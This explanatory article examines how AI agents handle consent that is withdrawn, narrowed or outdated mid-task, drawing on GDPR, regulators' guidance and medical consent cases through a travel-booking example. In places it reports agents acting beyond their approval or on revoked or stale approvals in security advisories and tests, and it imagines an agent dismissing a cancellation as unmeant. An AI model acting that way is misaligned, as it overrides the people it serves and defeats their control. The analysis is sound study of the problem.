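# How AI agents should track and respect consent that changes during a task

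## What does it mean for consent to change while an agent is working?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money on someone's behalf. Consent is a person's agreement to a particular act that affects them, their data or their property. People usually give consent at one moment, but an agent then takes many actions, sometimes hours or days later. In the meantime, a person may withdraw their consent or agree to less than before, and someone else whose consent also matters may become involved.

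Travel booking shows the problem on a small scale. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company's agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Suppose Ana asks such an agent to book a hotel and flights for a family trip, with flights at up to $400 each. She gives it her relatives' passport details for the airline's forms, then turns to other things while it works.

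### How an agent runs

A language model by itself only continues text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into action. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many jobs for the harness, including deciding which tools the model may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. In Ana's case, the harness sends the model her request and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as a flight search with dates and airports. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends it all back to the model, which writes the next call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the same loop, with dozens of actions in a row.

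The text that reaches the model at each step is its context window. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), everything a model does depends on this window, so the model cannot take Ana's change of mind into account until it is in the window. Claude Code gives its user two ways to get it there. Pressing a key stops the agent at once and cancels the running tool call. Typing a correction without stopping the agent puts the message in a queue, and the model receives it when the current tool calls finish, before the next step. This delay is short by human standards, but if the current call is a hotel payment, the model receives the correction after the payment has gone through.

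The window also has limited room. When it fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Ana set her $400 limit in her first message, so the summary may leave it out.

Harnesses also store memory outside the context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this window from a scratchpad for the current work and a long-term database, which can outlive the task. A passport number that an agent saves in that database in June will still be there in December unless somebody removes it, even if its owner has since withdrawn consent.

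On a long job, the main agent may hand parts of the work to sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own context windows. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts without the earlier conversation and returns a summary when it finishes. A sub-agent looking for hotels would work from its original brief, while Ana's later messages would go to the main agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, warns of this kind of gap, where a user ends consent partway through a task and another agent may carry on as though it still held.

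### Consent, permission and ability

An agent's technical ability is whatever its tools and passwords let it do. Its permission is what someone's consent or a standing rule allows it to do at a given moment. An agent might therefore be able to delete a file but not have permission to. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from a terminal, and a separate setting determines which commands it may run without asking.

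*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two security terms: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether policy and the user's delegation allow a particular action. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for what it is about to do. If Ana gives her agent access to her email to find booking confirmations, it can also read her medical correspondence, although she hasn't authorized it to.

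Ana's consent is not always enough, either. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf. The airline therefore refuses the booking even if Ana agrees to it and her agent is able to make it. The person or organisation whose instructions an agent acts on is its principal, here Ana. A third party is anyone else whose consent matters to the task, or who claims to give it. Here, the third parties include the airline and the relatives whose passport details Ana has handed over.

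Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. An agent therefore needs to ask which acts the consent covers, with which data, for which recipients and purpose, and for how long. Manson, in a chapter also called *The Scope of Consent*, stresses that a person who consents keeps their rights and makes a limited exception to them, for some people to do some things. Someone who consents doesn't expect to be asked about every step within those limits, just as someone who lends out a car doesn't expect a phone call at every junction.

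Many systems record an approval so that they can look it up, check it and cancel it later. This record is called a grant, and it can stop matching the consent behind it. If Ana ends her consent, she has withdrawn it, but cancelling the grant is a separate technical operation called revocation. If she withdraws her consent and the grant is not revoked, the database still shows a valid approval. An agent that relies on it acts on a stale permission, which is one for which the consent has ended, narrowed or stopped fitting the facts.

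### One approval, many actions

A single approval works well for card payments. The payments company Mastercard points out that when a customer taps a card or clicks "buy", every party understands what the customer authorized and when. The approval and the payment are for the same purchase and happen seconds apart.

Four companies, including Mastercard, followed this pattern in a demonstration where an AI agent bought a plane ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the agent found a real flight, and the user approved the exact booking and price before the payment and ticketing went through. A payment that didn't match that approval could not go through, and any later purchase needs a new approval.

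That user approved one well-defined purchase, but Ana agreed to a goal before most of the steps toward it had been defined. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which proposes a consent system for agents' tools, criticises older permission models from the web and mobile phones for assuming that somebody can foresee the protected resources, when an agent's actions and the data they touch emerge during the run. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant provider, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first provider already has the address.

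*Options, Not Clicks* notes that steps can also add up to something the user never agreed to, even when each one is acceptable. Ana might be happy for an airline to have Luis's passport number, an insurer the travel dates and a courier the home address, but be appalled to find that one ticket reseller has all three.

The person giving consent also learns things during the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. Forty steps in, Ana knows more about how the agent works than she did when she approved the task.

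It also matters what can still be stopped. An effect is the lasting change that an action makes, such as a sent message or a booked ticket, and its commit point is the last moment when the system can still withhold it. A card payment has one commit point, right after the user approves it. Ana's trip has perhaps a dozen, spread over a day, and at any of them her morning approval may no longer fit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the system allowed it. The study recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. Asking Ana before every step would also keep her approval current, but the interruptions would soon defeat the purpose of delegating the trip.

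### The ways consent changes

The simplest change is withdrawal. A person can also narrow their consent, for instance to one use instead of any use, or widen it, as when Ana writes that $450 is all right for the flight home. An agent can still overstep after consent is widened. Ana's new limit applies only to the flight home, so an agent that uses it for every flight has gone beyond what she agreed to.

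Consent can also expire. *Legal Basis* (2026), a specification by the W3C Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group for recording consent in machine-readable form, provides for consent that lasts until a date, until an event such as the closing of an account, for a set period, or without end. People rarely specify how long their consent lasts. Manson imagines a woman who says yes to a kiss, but the man then runs out of the room. He might return after a forty-minute bike ride, a week's holiday, or twenty years. Her consent surely expires at some point, even though she never said when.

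Sometimes nobody changes their mind about an approval, but one of its premises changes. A premise is a fact that the approval depended on, such as a price or the version of a file. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes a case in which someone approves an update to a work ticket at version 7, and the ticket then advances to version 8. The approval is still on record, but nobody approved the update for version 8. Manson gives a similar case in which one of two co-owners lets a friend use something, unaware that the other has already sold it. Her permission is sincere but has no effect.

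Finally, a third party may give or refuse consent during the task, including someone the principal had not thought to ask.

The W3C group's specification sorts consent into ten statuses and treats only two of them, given and renewed, as valid for processing personal data. Withdrawn, expired and refused consent are invalid. Consent that an organisation has only requested, or whose status is unknown, is also invalid, which leaves an agent little room to proceed on a guess. The specification is a community document, not an official W3C standard. It has no status for consent that still stands but covers less than before, so a system would presumably have to record the narrower consent as a new one.

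An agent can act without authorization even when nothing has changed. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts had changed, such as when a script was rewritten after someone had approved it.

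A change may be announced to the agent or happen silently. Announcements include a message from Ana and the note Claude Code adds to the context when a file the model read earlier changes on disk. A fare may rise silently from $380 to $430 while the agent is filling in passenger names, though the agent could discover this by checking the price again. The agent has no way to look up other silent changes, such as Ana deciding she would rather stay at home and telling only her sister.

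Checking for changes helps only if the agent checks the fact that changed. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software release, but the approval service then revokes the only approval for it. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check on their versions passes and the release goes out. When they had no signal of a change, all five models in Santos-Grueiro's tests usually went ahead.

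### Ana's afternoon

By midday the agent has reserved a hotel and found flights at $380, and a sub-agent is comparing airport transfers. Then the messages start.

Ana cancels the hotel booking, which is an announced withdrawal of consent. The agent now has to decide how to handle the part of the task she has stopped halfway. The reservation already exists, and undoing it may cost a fee. The hotel has the family's names, and the sub-agent is still pricing taxis to the hotel.

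Ana's brother Luis lets the agent use his passport number only for the flight. He is narrowing a consent that Ana had assumed on his behalf. "For the flight" seems to cover the airline's check-in page but not a car-hire form, and it may or may not cover flight insurance. It is also unclear what his limit means for copies of the number already in stored memory or in a sub-agent's instructions.

An email then arrives in Ana's inbox saying that cousin Rosa has agreed to pay with her own card. If this is true, the agent may now spend Rosa's money. The sender could be Rosa, a relative who spoke to her, or a stranger who wants the agent to charge a card. It is unclear whose word counts as Rosa's consent, and whether that consent would cover only her own ticket or everyone's.

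Meanwhile, the fare has risen to $430, but nobody has told the agent, and the payment page is open. Does the agent check the price against Ana's limit again before paying? If it does, should it go back to her or keep looking?

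## What does data-protection law require when consent is withdrawn or a use changes?

In the EU, Luis's message about his passport number has legal consequences. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it, passing it on and deleting it. All of this is called processing. Luis is the data subject, the person the data describe. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and a processor does the work on a controller's behalf. The UK has kept its own version of these rules since leaving the EU.

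### Who has to follow the rules

The GDPR probably doesn't apply to Ana. Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activities by private individuals, and booking a family trip looks like one. But under recital 18, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities, and the agent's provider is one of them.

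It is harder to say whether the provider is a controller or a processor. It looks like a processor while it only carries out Ana's instructions, though an unusual one, because the person instructing it falls outside the regulation. If it keeps Luis's passport number to speed up later bookings or improve its product, it has chosen its own purpose and is a controller for that use.

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, explains how these roles apply when organisations use agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). In its examples, an outside service that handles personal data for part of the organisation's task is a processor, and a car-hire agency is a separate controller. The AEPD doesn't analyse agents used in the home, but notes that they may raise compliance questions too. The rest of Luis's example treats the provider as a controller,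 since that role carries most of the duties.

### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the data subject's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Ana typing in her brother Luis's passport number was not a statement or action by him. Her assumption that he wouldn't mind did not give the provider his consent, so the provider needed another legal ground to use the number that morning.

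Luis's own message might not be enough either. According to recital 42, informed consent requires knowing at least who the controller is and what the data are for, and Luis may know only that Ana is using some app. Under Article 7(1), the provider must also be able to show that he consented, which would be difficult if its only evidence is Ana's account of a family conversation.

Suppose the provider had obtained valid consent. When Ana entered Luis's passport number, the provider sent him a link that named the company and asked whether it could use the number for the trip's bookings, and he tapped "agree". His afternoon message would then withdraw part of that consent. Because consent under Article 6(1)(a) is for "one or more specific purposes", he can withdraw it for car hire and keep it for the flight.

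### What withdrawal does

Under Article 7(3), Luis may withdraw his consent at any time. The provider must have told him this before he agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. The European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national authorities agree on how to read the law, gives an example in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A music festival's ticket page asks buyers to click yes or no to marketing, but anyone who later changes their mind has to phone a call centre during office hours. The Board considers this a breach because a phone call takes more effort than a click that works around the clock. By the same reasoning, a provider that took Luis's consent with one tap can't make him withdraw it through a settings page that only Ana can open.

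Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. If the agent sent the number to a car-hire company at noon and Luis's message came at three, sending it was still lawful. From three o'clock on, the provider has to stop the uses for which he has withdrawn consent, although the GDPR doesn't explain how to stop software partway through a booking. According to the Board, the provider also can't charge him for withdrawing or give him a worse service because of it. Dropping Luis from the flight because he had refused car hire would presumably count as worse service.

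### When the data may stay

Consent is one of six grounds for processing in Article 6(1). The others are a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the data subject's interests outweigh them. Withdrawing consent removes only that ground. An airline that has sold Luis a ticket still needs his details to carry him, and may still have to give his passport number to border authorities, even if he has told the agent that he withdraws consent.

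When a person withdraws consent, Article 17(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the controller to erase the data without undue delay, unless another legal ground covers the processing.

Under the Board's guidelines, a controller can't use that condition to swap consent for another ground once consent causes trouble. It has to settle its ground before it collects the data, so the provider couldn't answer Luis by claiming that it had a legitimate interest in his passport number all along. A controller may have two purposes from the start, such as performing a contract and, with the customer's consent, sending advertisements. If the customer later withdraws consent, the company must stop the advertisements but can keep the data it needs for the contract.

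By three o'clock there may be half a dozen copies of Luis's number, and the result differs from copy to copy.

| Where the number is | What happens after Luis's message |
|---|---|
| The airline's booking record | It may stay, because the airline has grounds of its own and Luis still agrees to this use. |
| A car-hire form that the agent has filled in but not sent | The agent must not send it, and the number has to come out of the draft. |
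| A car-hire company that received the number at noon | The provider has to tell the company, which may keep the number only if it has a ground of its own. |
| The agent's long-term memory | It may stay for as long as the flight requires, for that use only. |
| The instructions of a sub-agent comparing hire cars | The number has to go. |
| The provider's logs | The number has to go unless a separate ground, such as a legal duty or security, covers keeping it. |

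Logs, which are easy to forget, are described by the AEPD as a shadow memory alongside the one the agent works from. If several tasks share a model, its logs collect personal data from all of them. Outside services that the agent calls may keep logs too. The AEPD expects organisations to design both kinds of memory so that people can exercise their rights, including erasure, and recommends separating stored data by purpose and by case. If all the data were stored together, the provider would have to search everything to find each copy of Luis's number, and the agent could come across it while filling in a car-hire form.

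Providers often keep data for reasons of their own. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited the privacy settings that companies document for 30 AI products in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. Google keeps all prompts and outputs from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to detect policy violations. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days, and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. This retention may well be lawful under another ground, but it means that data described as "deleted" can remain on a server for another month.

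### When the purpose changes

A use can become unlawful even if nobody withdraws consent. The principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. This principle matters if, for example, the agent has booked the flight and finds travel insurance at a good price, but the insurer's form asks for a passport number.

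Article 6(4) lists what a controller must weigh when a new purpose doesn't rest on the person's consent or on a specific law:

- the link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, in particular its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption.

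Luis said "only", and a passport number is useful to fraudsters. Both facts weigh against using the number for the insurance, though one could argue for it because the insurance concerns the same flight and Luis might be glad of it.

The provider shouldn't be weighing these factors, however, because the Board says that a controller relying on consent needs further consent to use the data for another purpose, unless another ground fits the situation better. Its example is a cable television company whose subscribers agreed to let it use their viewing habits to suggest films. If the company later wants to let advertisers target them with the same data, it has to ask again. So the agent should ask Luis about the insurance, or buy a policy that doesn't need his passport number.

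The provider could try to avoid such questions by describing the original purpose so broadly that it covers any use. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, identified this as a risk of AI agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on the technology. It also warned that agents may find new uses for personal data on their own, including data an organisation collected for another purpose. If the provider asked Luis to agree to "whatever the agent needs", it is hard to see how his consent could be specific.

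### Who must be told

Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must inform each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Luis asks who the recipients are, the provider has to tell him. To do either, the provider needs a record of where the agent sent his number. That record has to include failed booking attempts, because a car-hire company that turned the booking down may still have the number.

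The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022). Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories using details it received from other phone companies, and passed those details on to other publishers. On 13 January 2019, a customer of Telenet, one of those phone companies, asked Proximus to keep him out of its directories and everyone else's. Proximus changed the code on his record so that his details would stay private.

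On 31 January Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark his details as confidential. Proximus's system processed the update automatically, which put him back in the directory. He discovered this in August and complained. The Belgian authority fined Proximus €20,000, Proximus appealed, and the appeal court put several questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court treated the man's request as both a withdrawal of consent and a request for erasure, although he had only asked to be left out of a phone book. Luis presumably doesn't need to use legal terms either. The Court also held that, where several controllers rely on one consent for the same purpose, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That controller must then tell the companies it gave the data to and the company that supplied it, and they must pass the withdrawal on in turn. Otherwise a person who had agreed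 once would have to track down every publisher, and withdrawing would be much harder than agreeing.

Agents could easily repeat Proximus's mistake. Suppose the agent deletes Luis's passport number from the car-hire part of its memory. The next morning it reads through Ana's inbox for booking details, finds the email in which Luis first sent her the number, and saves it again for every purpose. To prevent this, the provider needs to keep a record of the withdrawal after the agent deletes the number, and the agent has to check anything it collects later against that record. The record doesn't need to contain the passport number.

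The ruling also fills a gap in Article 19, which applies when a controller erases, corrects or restricts data. The provider still needs Luis's number for the flight, so it may not have erased it. In *Proximus* the Court based the duty to inform others on the controller's general responsibility to prevent breaches, under Articles 5(2) and 24, read together with Article 19. The controller has to pass on the withdrawal itself. The provider should therefore tell the car-hire company about Luis's message even while it lawfully keeps his number for the airline.

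The Court also held that the phone customer had consented to publication in a directory, so his consent extended to other publishers with the same purpose, even if he didn't know all their names when he gave it. By that reasoning, if the first airline sells out and the agent books with another, Luis's consent "for the flight" may still hold. But a provider would be unwise to rely on this, because the Court was interpreting the telephone-directory rules in the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, and those rules require companies to tell subscribers in advance that others may receive their data.

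The Board is also stricter in its guidelines, where it asks a controller to name every organisation that will rely on the consent. A provider can't name an airline that its agent hasn't found yet, but it can tell Luis at the start that the number will go to whichever airline sells the ticket.

### What regulators have said about agents

None of these rules was written with agents in mind, and in 2026 regulators began to explain how they apply. In January, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It also expects agents' complicated data flows to make it harder to remove sensitive information, such as health data, after a person withdraws consent.

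A month later, the AEPD gave more practical advice. It said people should be able to give, change or withdraw consent within an agent's chain of steps, even when those steps use several organisations' databases. The AEPD suggests letting people choose by category of data, type of processing and recipient, and keeping lists of what they allow and forbid. Luis's message would fit such a system as an entry that allows only airlines to receive his passport number. But the AEPD presents these as measures to consider, and sets no format for the lists or deadline for acting on a change.

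The UK is preparing more detailed rules. In October, the ICO turned to AI agents after securing changes from ten AI developers (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's Richard Nevinson said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." The regulator then asked companies for evidence on agents by 20 November, including on logging and on who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO had not yet published its guidance on those subjects when it released *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, on 13 November.

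In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would require websites and apps to accept machine-readable signals of people's privacy choices, so that a browser could refuse consent on its user's behalf. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the amendments before they can take effect.

### The missing privacy field

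Even a provider that wants to pass on Luis's withdrawal has no standard way to do it. Agents mostly communicate through two protocols (shared formats for messages between programs), and neither has a field for privacy preferences. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to each other. Of the 22 companies that Kochar and colleagues examined in October 2026, 16 use MCP in their own products and five use A2A.

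A browser with Global Privacy Control switched on attaches a short signal to every request, indicating that the user does not want their data sold or shared, and California law requires businesses to honour it. This works because all the user's requests pass through the browser. But an agent may hand a booking to a travel company's agent, which passes the traveller's name and dates to a hotel's agent, and the traveller usually knows about only the first agent.

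Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to test whether a preference could be passed along such a chain. They put the preference in the "meta" field, a general-purpose slot that both protocols already have. In a test where agents planned a trip to Japan, the preference was included with every message between agents and every call to a tool. The system then stopped saving the trip to the user's profile, and the user got the same itinerary as before.

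In another prototype, which is close to Ana's case, an agent books a weekend away, which includes buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to an airline. If the user has stated no preferences, the platform treats its own default settings as the user's consent, and four of the six actions go ahead without approval. If the user has stated preferences, the agent has to ask before doing anything they haven't explicitly allowed, and declines the action if nobody answers.

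These were demonstrations by researchers who controlled the whole system. A signal in the "meta" field works only if the company receiving it understands it and chooses to obey it. When one prototype queried eight technology publishers, those that honoured the signal stopped logging the calls, but the model provider's own log stayed almost the same.

A signal attached to outgoing data would also reach the car-hire company before Luis withdrew his consent. At noon, it would correctly show that he agreed. When he changes his mind at three, the agent may have no reason to contact the company again, and so no message to attach a new signal to. Passing on his withdrawal requires a separate message to everyone who already has the number, in a format that lets them match it to the right record and act on it.

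## What does medical practice teach about consent that changes partway?

Data-protection law sets out what a company owes Luis after he withdraws consent, but it offers little help in deciding whether to stop work that is under way. Doctors have faced that decision for more than a century, often with the patient already on the operating table.

### Consent as a process

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK. Its current guidance took effect on 9 November 2020, and one of its seven principles, as listed in the MDU Journal's *Seven principles of consent*, is that decision making is an ongoing process built on dialogue. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* applies this to the gap between a patient's agreement and the treatment. A patient may agree to an operation in March and have it in May. The doctor should go over the decision again immediately before starting and,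 if treatment continues over time, arrange regular reviews. The GMC considers a review particularly important in six situations:

- a colleague, and not this doctor, had the original discussion with the patient
- significant time has passed
- the patient's condition has changed
- the doctor has reason to believe the patient might have changed their mind
- some aspect of the treatment has changed
- new information about any of the options might lead the patient to choose differently.

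Most of these situations have a counterpart in Ana's afternoon. A sub-agent that has only its original brief is like a doctor who never met the patient, and a fare that has risen from $380 to $430 is like a change in some aspect of the treatment. The fourth situation requires more of the doctor, because a patient who has gone quiet or started asking about alternatives may give reason enough for a review without having withdrawn anything. The GMC also suggests regularly reviewing decisions to do nothing, which are easy to forget. If Ana turned down travel insurance in the morning and only non-refundable flights are left by evening, she might want to reconsider.

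A person can agree to every step and still be uninformed about the whole. A Canadian patient named Denman had a series of elective procedures, suffered complications and was left paralysed on one side of his body. According to Law Times' *Appeal court confirms doctors liable in medical malpractice case*, his doctors had told him about each procedure he underwent, but the trial judge found that his consent was not informed and awarded him $8.5 million. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the finding in 2024. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies duty to obtain informed consent in multi-step treatment* explains that doctors must obtain informed consent for the course of procedures as well as for each one. An agent could fail Ana in the same way if it got her approval for a non-refundable flight, then for the only hotel with rooms left, then for a long transfer from the airport to the hotel, when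 she would have refused the trip if she had seen the whole plan at the start.

### A test stopped and resumed

In December 1980 Giovanna Ciarlariello, a maintenance worker at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto, developed a severe headache at work and went to the emergency department. Doctors diagnosed bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. To find the aneurysm they needed an angiogram, in which a doctor passes a thin tube called a catheter up from the groin, injects dye into the arteries that lead to the brain and spine, and takes X-rays. *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* (Bélanger-Hardy, 1993) recounts what happened next and how three courts ruled on it.

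Ciarlariello spoke mainly Italian. Before the first angiogram the radiologist, Dr Keller, explained the risks and had her sign a consent form. The signed form looked valid, but Keller doubted the consent behind it because the patient was drowsy from sedatives and seemed to understand little English. She destroyed the form and sent her back to Mount Sinai for the doctors there to consult her family. Ciarlariello's daughter Vera interpreted another explanation and signed a new form while her mother looked on.

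Ciarlariello's first angiogram was inconclusive, and she had a second on 29 December. Dr Greco examined two arteries without trouble. During the third, she began to moan, cry out, breathe faster and draw up her legs. Greco secured the catheter so that it wouldn't break inside her, and Keller came in from the next room. Once Ciarlariello had her breath back, she told them that was enough and to stop the test, and they did. Her right hand was numb and she couldn't move it, but within minutes she had recovered apart from some weakness.

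About ten minutes after the interruption, Keller brought up continuing. She explained that only one artery was left and that it would take five minutes, and Ciarlariello said they could go ahead. After the final injection, an extremely rare reaction to the dye left Ciarlariello almost completely paralysed. She and her family sued, and she died before the first appeal.

The trial judge found that she had "freely reactivated her consent" and that nobody needed to explain the risks again. The Court of Appeal also found the doctors not liable, but it treated finishing the test as a medical decision, reasoning that "legal precision must give way to medical judgment". In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected the Court of Appeal's reasoning, although it too found the doctors not liable.

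The Supreme Court started from the principle that a patient's right to decide which procedures to undergo includes a right to have one stopped. When a patient indicates that they want to stop, the doctor has to comply. Whether the patient has withdrawn consent depends on the evidence, and sedation can make it hard to tell whether they were capable of withdrawing it. The Court proposed no test for such cases. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if they have the slightest doubt.

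The Court allowed an exception only when the medical evidence shows that stopping would threaten the patient's life or cause immediate and serious health problems. Bélanger-Hardy argues for reading this exception narrowly. A surgeon has to close an open wound and a radiologist has to take the catheter out, even if the patient has just told them to stop, but neither may use the exception to finish the procedure against the patient's will. The doctors in Toronto faced this problem when Ciarlariello told them to stop. They drew the catheter partway back but left it inserted while they waited.

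To resume, a doctor needs new informed consent, but the Court didn't require a full repetition of the risks. Doctors must answer the patient's concerns about resuming and disclose any changes the patient would want to know about before deciding, including changes in the risks, the need to continue, or anything else that could alter how the patient weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. The Court didn't accept the defendants' argument that consent, once given, lasts for the whole treatment. The defendants had also argued that repeating the risks would only frighten a sick and anxious patient. Various doctors had explained the risks to Ciarlariello or her daughter six times, and the courts found that the episode hadn't changed those risks.

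Bélanger-Hardy accepts the outcome but doubts that the second consent was as free as the courts assumed. Ciarlariello was lying on an examination table with a catheter in her groin, ten minutes after a terrifying episode, surrounded by the people who wanted to finish the test. They asked permission to carry on rather than offering her a choice between carrying on and stopping. Her daughter or a social worker could have spent a few minutes alone with her. Bélanger-Hardy also criticises the evidence behind the finding that a reasonable patient would have continued. It came from people who had agreed to an angiogram before having one, and someone who has just stopped a test in distress may well be harder to persuade.

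The same doubt would apply if Ana said "stop" and the agent cheerfully replied that only the payment was left and it would take ten seconds. That may be true, as Keller's statement was, but it encourages her to say yes. A fairer message would present dropping the booking as prominently as finishing it, and would mention whatever has changed since she first agreed, including the $430 fare.

### The other ear

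Ciarlariello could at least speak. In the older American case of *Mohr v. Williams*, the plan changed while the patient was unconscious.

Mohr consulted Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a large polyp and probable disease in the small bones, and she agreed to an operation on that ear. He had been unable to examine her left ear fully, and she believed nothing was wrong with it. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined the left ear properly and found it in worse condition than the right, which was less serious than he had expected. He showed the left ear to her family doctor, who was there at her request and agreed with the diagnosis. Williams then operated on the left ear, skilfully and successfully. Mohr said the operation had damaged her hearing, and sued him for assault and battery. A jury awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge found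 the amount excessive and ordered a new trial.

Both sides appealed, and the Minnesota Supreme Court decided *Mohr v. Williams* in 1905. Justice Brown compared a patient's agreement to a contract that authorises the doctor to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Good results and good intentions didn't make up for the missing consent, although a jury could consider them when setting damages. The court upheld the order for a new trial and left a jury to decide whether the facts amounted to consent or an emergency.

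Brown did allow a surgeon to extend an operation the patient had agreed to if, while performing it, he found an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. Williams's actions didn't fit this exception well. He had discovered the disease in a separate examination, after deciding that the authorised operation was unnecessary, and the evidence did not establish that the ear needed immediate surgery.

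The surgeon also couldn't rely on the family doctor, who had raised no objection. Mohr had asked the family doctor to come because she was afraid of the anaesthetic, and nothing showed that she had authorised him to agree to a different operation. His second opinion made the diagnosis more reliable, but it didn't add to her consent. In Ana's case, a second sub-agent might confirm that a package holiday is better value than the flights and hotel she asked for. It could easily be right, but Ana still wouldn't have agreed to the package.

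### When the patient can't decide

Both cases raise the question of capacity, which is a person's ability to make a particular decision. Under the Ontario statute that Bélanger-Hardy discusses, a patient is capable if they can understand the information relevant to a treatment and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Someone may be capable of choosing lunch but not of deciding about brain surgery, and capacity can come and go within a day.

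A doctor who wants to continue a procedure may be tempted to treat a patient's change of mind as a loss of capacity. 39 Essex Chambers, a group of English barristers, summarises a lawsuit in which a woman said she had withdrawn consent partway through an angiogram. The hospital argued, among other things, that she lacked the capacity to withdraw it at the time. An agent can make similar excuses for ignoring an inconvenient instruction. For example, it might conclude that Ana "probably didn't mean" her cancellation because it conflicts with her earlier goal, when it could settle the matter by sending her a short message to ask.

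People can also decide in advance. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) concerned a woman who arrived at hospital unconscious, carrying a card that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions. The doctor gave her blood anyway. The court held him liable for battery because her refusal still applied while she was unconscious, and she received $20,000 for mental distress.

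But an advance decision can stop fitting the facts. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse specified treatments ahead of time, and a valid refusal that applies to the situation binds doctors. The refusal is no longer valid, however, if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances have arisen which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected their decision. For example, a woman who refused a drug because of its side effects might have accepted a newer version without them. Her refusal depended on a premise, as Ana's approval of a $380 fare did.

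Without an advance decision, someone else, called a surrogate or substitute decision-maker, has to decide for the patient. According to the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), the province's law ranks the people who may decide, and doctors must go to the highest-ranking one who qualifies rather than any relative who volunteers. A substitute must be capable of making the decision, at least 16 unless they are the patient's parent, and not barred by a court order. If the patient regains capacity, their own decision takes precedence over the substitute's.

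A surrogate must also decide by the right standard. Cleveland Clinic's *Medical, ethical and legal aspects of end-of-life dilemmas in the ICU* describes substituted judgment, in which the clinical team seeks the person who would best reflect the patient's own goals. Under this standard, a daughter who would want every possible treatment for herself should refuse it for a father who had always said he wouldn't want it. English law uses a best-interests standard instead, but the decision-maker must still consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

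In *Malette*, the Ontario court adopted three conditions, quoted by Bélanger-Hardy, for treating a patient without consent in an emergency. First, the patient must be unable to decide, with no authorised substitute available. Second, waiting must appear to risk death or serious bodily injury. Third, a reasonable person would consent to the treatment, and this patient probably would too. The third condition explains why the card mattered so much, since the card was strong evidence of what this patient would have said.

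### Leaving a study

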